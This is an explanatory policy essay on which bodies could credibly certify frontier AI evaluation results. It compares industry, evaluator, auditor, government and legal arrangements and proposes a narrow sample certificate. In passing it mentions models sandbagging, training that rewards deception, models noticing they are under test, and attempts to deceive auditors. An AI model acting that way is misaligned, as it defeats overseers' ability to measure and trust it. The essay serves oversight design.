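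Rivals might more readily accept INPO's procedure for accrediting utilities' training programmes. A separate board grants the accreditation, and each decision goes to a panel of five, three of whom do not work for a nuclear utility. The NRC checks the process every year. A panel like this could judge AI evaluators without showing any developer's secrets to another developer.

Developers could also adopt Gujarat's central pool and random assignment without waiting for a law. They would each pay in, approve a list of evaluators in advance, and accept whichever one they were assigned. Random rechecks would need adjustment, because there are so few frontier models. If checkers repeat a fifth of all assessments, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has only an 11% chance of escaping every check (0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who assesses three models in a year and falsifies all three would escape about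 half the time (0.8³). A second team should therefore probably recheck every assessment.

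## Who could certify AI evaluation results, and what would make their word count?

In December 2026 nobody certifies AI evaluation results, but several organisations do part of that work or want to. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body. Outside evaluators have published the terms they think they should work under. The nonprofit AVERI has designed a system for auditing whole companies, and some governments have their own testers. Before relying on any of them, a competitor would want to know who controls it, what it has access to and what it can do to a developer that misbehaves.

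### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because testing on this scale needs expensive staff and computers. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

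Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). By 6 December they had apparently not launched it.

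A fuller account of the plan comes from 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. It lists four tasks for the Authority:

- Support third-party testing of models before release.
- Set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Spell out how developers should carry out the promises they have already made voluntarily.
- Accredit auditors and audit firms.

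The working group has not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members think the US government's testing centre, CAISI, has too few resources and want to add to its tests. The group also has not decided who can join. The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They could come under the rules later if their models crossed a capability threshold set by the Authority.

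The plan copies FINRA but lacks the two sources of FINRA's force, oversight by a government agency and the power to shut a firm out of the market. A developer could leave the Authority and keep selling its models. The government may give the plan some official standing. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

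Accrediting auditors is probably the task that would help competitors most. Each developer now decides for itself which outsiders are qualified. If the founders wrote the accreditation rules together, no single company could pass off a lenient amateur's review as an audit. All three would still have an interest in rules that were easy to pass, though.

### The evaluators' terms and OpenAI's

In September the heads of several AI companies called for "embedding" outside evaluators, which means letting them work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. The evaluators replied with conditions. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluation organisations. The letter asks for at least the following:

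- Developers do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and never make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, their access and their terms. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish both findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process.
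- Developers do not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and its funding is secure if they try.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from exceptions to protect the data of customers and other outsiders.

The Forum offers its AEF-1 standard as an example of how to turn such conditions into fixed terms, and it counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* among the standard's early uses. These terms protect an evaluator's honesty but do much less to ensure validity, since an evaluator could meet all of them and still run a poor test.

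OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that they rest on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific, testable assertion about a model, with its conditions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases and check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions and whether the training rewarded deception.

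The two documents agree that one outside evaluator is not enough. They differ on three points that matter to a competitor:

| | The Forum's letter | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The company's systems, practices and serious incidents | Mainly the company's own safety cases and safeguards |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged staff | "Grey box" (partial) access for testing safeguards |
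| Before publication | Redactions only, on listed grounds | Time to fix what the assessors find, and a right to request redactions |

Starting from a safety case would give auditors some of the clear claims that Ajeya Cotra thinks they lack. But the company writes the safety case, so an assessor who checks only those claims could miss a danger the company never mentioned. OpenAI does say that assessors should be able to "identify risks we may have missed".

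Giving a company time to fix a problem is sensible when publication would show attackers how to exploit it. But if the final report describes only the repaired system, competitors would not learn that the developer's own tests had missed the flaw. An evaluator could satisfy both documents by publishing the results from before and after the repair.

The Forum's terms also have a gap, because they allow redactions that protect "critical interests in intellectual property", and a developer could argue that almost anything about its research qualifies. The letter's wording would not clearly have prevented Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment.

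### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that AVERI published with researchers from many other organisations, would have auditors examine a whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. It grades audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from 1 to 4, according to how much confidence a reader can place in their conclusions.

| Level | Length | What the auditors see | What they could detect | When feasible (estimate of January 2026) |
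|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Already |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training and test logs, safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Carelessness, and results chosen to look good | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Years | The inner workings of every model, and major decisions as they happen | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Possibly early 2027 |
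| 4 | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and surprise inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditors | Possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment in the near future. AVERI recommends Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies.

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for a competitor reading a system card. At Level 1 the auditors would not notice if the company had run twenty tests and reported five. At Level 2 they rerun a sample of the company's evaluations, look for sandbagging, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They could still miss a model or training run that the company hid from them.

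In one of the proposal's sample conclusions, a Level 1 auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That is honest, but a marketing department could quote the finding without mentioning that the evaluation lasted only three weeks. Readers could also misread the levels, which grade the audit rather than the company, so a Level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards were very poor.

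AVERI's plan has two features that the Authority's published tasks lack. An auditor's findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. A separate nonprofit would also serve as an "auditor of auditors", with the power to revoke accreditation. It would be based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards, so the companies could not simply write their own.

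### Government testers

A government can test a model without depending on the developer for money, and it can use secret intelligence about real attackers. But it also has political interests, and the American centre's recent history shows how these can make a government's findings less credible.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, Euronews reported in *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) that the centre had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Critics feared it might soften its findings on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons to suit the technology industry.

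A foreign developer could reasonably wonder whether CAISI treats American companies more gently, even if it never softens a finding. Britain's AI Security Institute has a better-established publishing record, but it could not make Anthropic submit its latest model in September. A result that two governments' testers reached separately would be more convincing than a result from either alone, since they answer to different politicians. The International Network's joint exercises have given them some practice.

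### What law and official pressure require

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator early on and cannot find one. Reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

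The Act backs the code by letting the European Commission demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to fine took effect only in August 2026, so there is little experience of how the Commission will use it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure and does not require an outside audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far third-party evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

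*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois has added a yearly audit. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning that it has too few people to do the checking. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California went further in November and proposed independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

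The federal government has so far preferred to rely on developers' promises. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it.

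On 3 December the companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) agreed on dates. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and the White House says the auditor will "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their minimum internal standards for controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

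Congress may replace the promise with a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private, independent verification organisations, and somebody would first have to judge those organisations competent.

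### The candidates compared

| | Who governs | Who pays | Access | Who decides on publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided; three developers are setting it up | Probably mostly developers | Undecided | Undecided | None announced |
| Evaluators on the Forum's terms | The evaluators themselves | Anyone, if pay does not depend on findings | Equal to highly privileged staff | The evaluator, after limited redactions | Bad publicity |
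| Auditors on AVERI's plan | Private firms or nonprofits, under an auditor of auditors | Unsettled | Grows with the level | Auditor and company; the board gets the full report | A bad public report; a bad auditor can lose accreditation |
| CAISI | The US government | Taxpayers | Mostly by agreement with developers | The government | None of its own |
| White House accord | Each company hires its own auditor | The company | Not specified | Not specified | None |
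| EU code and AI Act | The AI Office, though developers appoint the evaluators | The developer | "Appropriate", or compulsory if the Commission demands it | The developer and the AI Office | Fines |
| California's SB 53 | The state | The developer | None required for outsiders | The developer, which must explain redactions | Fines |

Few of the arrangements in the table combine penalties with independent evaluators. The EU and California can punish a developer for breaking the rules, but the developer or evaluators it has chosen do the routine testing. The Forum's terms would make evaluators independent, but a developer that rejects those terms loses only some goodwill. The accord has neither penalties nor independent evaluators. Each company will hire its own auditors, much as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

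These arrangements could be combined so that no developer would have to trust a single institution for everything. A law could require an evaluation, a neutral body could choose the evaluator from an accredited list, and the evaluator could work on the Forum's terms.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the Authority say that companies will control any body they set up. Bill Gates argued in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants "robust legal liability" and regulation instead. According to 李's summary, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

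Defenders can reply that the companies have the money, the computers and much of the expertise, and that Congress has passed nothing. The nuclear industry's inspectors show that a body can be strict with the companies that fund it, but they had a federal regulator behind them, and the utilities hardly competed. The defenders therefore have a good case for industry funding but a weak one for industry control. The founders could answer most of the criticism by paying into a common pool, giving outsiders a majority on the board and letting a public agency approve the standards.

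Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them" and "who gets to participate". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller laboratories were also unhappy about the secrecy of the government's own rules.

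The cost alone could favour large companies. If an audit costs $2 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it, while one with $100 million spends 2%. The founders answer that only the most capable models would need evaluation, which would exempt most small developers. That works if the threshold reflects how dangerous models are, but the founders would set it, and so decide which of their competitors face the expense. Public criteria, seats for smaller companies and fees in proportion to revenue would make the system fairer.

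Open-weight developers could be treated unfairly in another way. Outsiders can test their models more easily than anyone else's, because they don't need permission. But once thousands of people have copies of a model, its developer can't follow a rule that requires it to monitor users or withdraw the model after an accident. Some of that burden is deserved, since users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and nobody can recall it. A fair body would certify test results for open and closed models in the same way and leave release decisions to somebody else.

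Evaluators' connections also raise doubts. According to 李, the possible science advisers to the Authority include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, two have joined the funder Coefficient Giving, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a great deal of money into AI safety.

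These two kinds of connection would tend to bias evaluators in opposite directions. Someone who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to play down a danger, while someone who entered the field because they feared AI may be too ready to find one. A competitor should be more sceptical when the first person reports no danger and when the second reports one. Disclosure lets readers make this adjustment, and waiting periods between jobs reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Excluding everyone with such connections would leave few people who know how the models work. It would be better to add experts from other fields, such as software security, statistics or nuclear plant inspection, and to publish their disagreements.

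Even with everyone included, there may not be enough experts. If six companies each admitted three evaluators, as the Forum's call for several might imply, they would need 18 embedded teams, and second teams to recheck the work would double that. The EU allows for a shortage by making an exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Auditors can save effort by rerunning only a sample of a company's tests, and specialists in biology or cybersecurity can work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. Newcomers could also learn from accreditation requirements what they need to know, but none of these measures will produce many experienced evaluators by 31 December.

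The last objection is that evaluation methods lag behind the models, so any certificate will be out of date or wrong. Evaluators cannot tell how close they have come to eliciting a model's full capabilities, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. This objection rules out certifying that a model is safe, but it has less force against certifying that particular people ran a particular test and got a particular result.

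### The narrowest certificate worth having

A body that wanted to start now could issue a statement like this one, about an imaginary model:

> Between 1 and 26 February 2027, two accredited teams tested version 3.1 of Model X for skill at cyberattacks. We drew the teams by lot from a list that the developer had approved in advance. Each team gave the model 400 tasks, drawn separately at random from a large private pool, with ten attempts at each, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The developer had switched off the model's refusals. The teams measured success rates of 54% and 57%, each plus or minus 5 percentage points, so their results agree. Both teams registered their plans before testing and have accounted for every run. An examiner from neither team read a random tenth of the logs and found no cheating and no grading errors. In 9% of attempts, the model's output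 mentioned that it might be under test. We certify only that the teams ran these tests as described and obtained these results, not that the model is safe or that a more skilled or better-funded attacker could not get better results from it. The results apply only to this version and these kinds of task. We relied on the developer's word that this is the version it sells and that it has not kept the tasks or trained on them. This certificate expires on 31 August 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model.

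The body could use its own records to defend each claim it certifies. The three-point gap between the two teams' results gives an E of about 0.42 by the formula that laboratories use, well below 1, the level that signals disagreement. The teams could still share a weakness in elicitation, so the certificate reports their figures as what the model did, not the most it can do.

The certificate contains no pass mark. Whether a success rate of about 55% is dangerous depends on how well the tasks represent real attacks, and experts still disagree about that. The developer, its competitors and regulators could each apply their own threshold to the same certified figure. When deciding whether to relax its own safeguards, OpenAI would have more reason to believe a rival's certificate than the rival's system card, but it would still need a separate test of how well the rival's protections work.

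Admitting in the certificate that the body relied on the developer's word is awkward but necessary. Level 2 auditors could check the version, and a secure enclave could protect the questions once the technology works for the largest models. The body could then leave the admission out of later certificates.

Developers would have to agree before testing began that the body could publish any result. Otherwise they would release the favourable certificates and withhold the rest. The body should also announce each assessment when it starts, and report every year how many it completed, abandoned and later withdrew. Kew's committee published the number of watches that failed, so buyers could see that not every watch earned a certificate.
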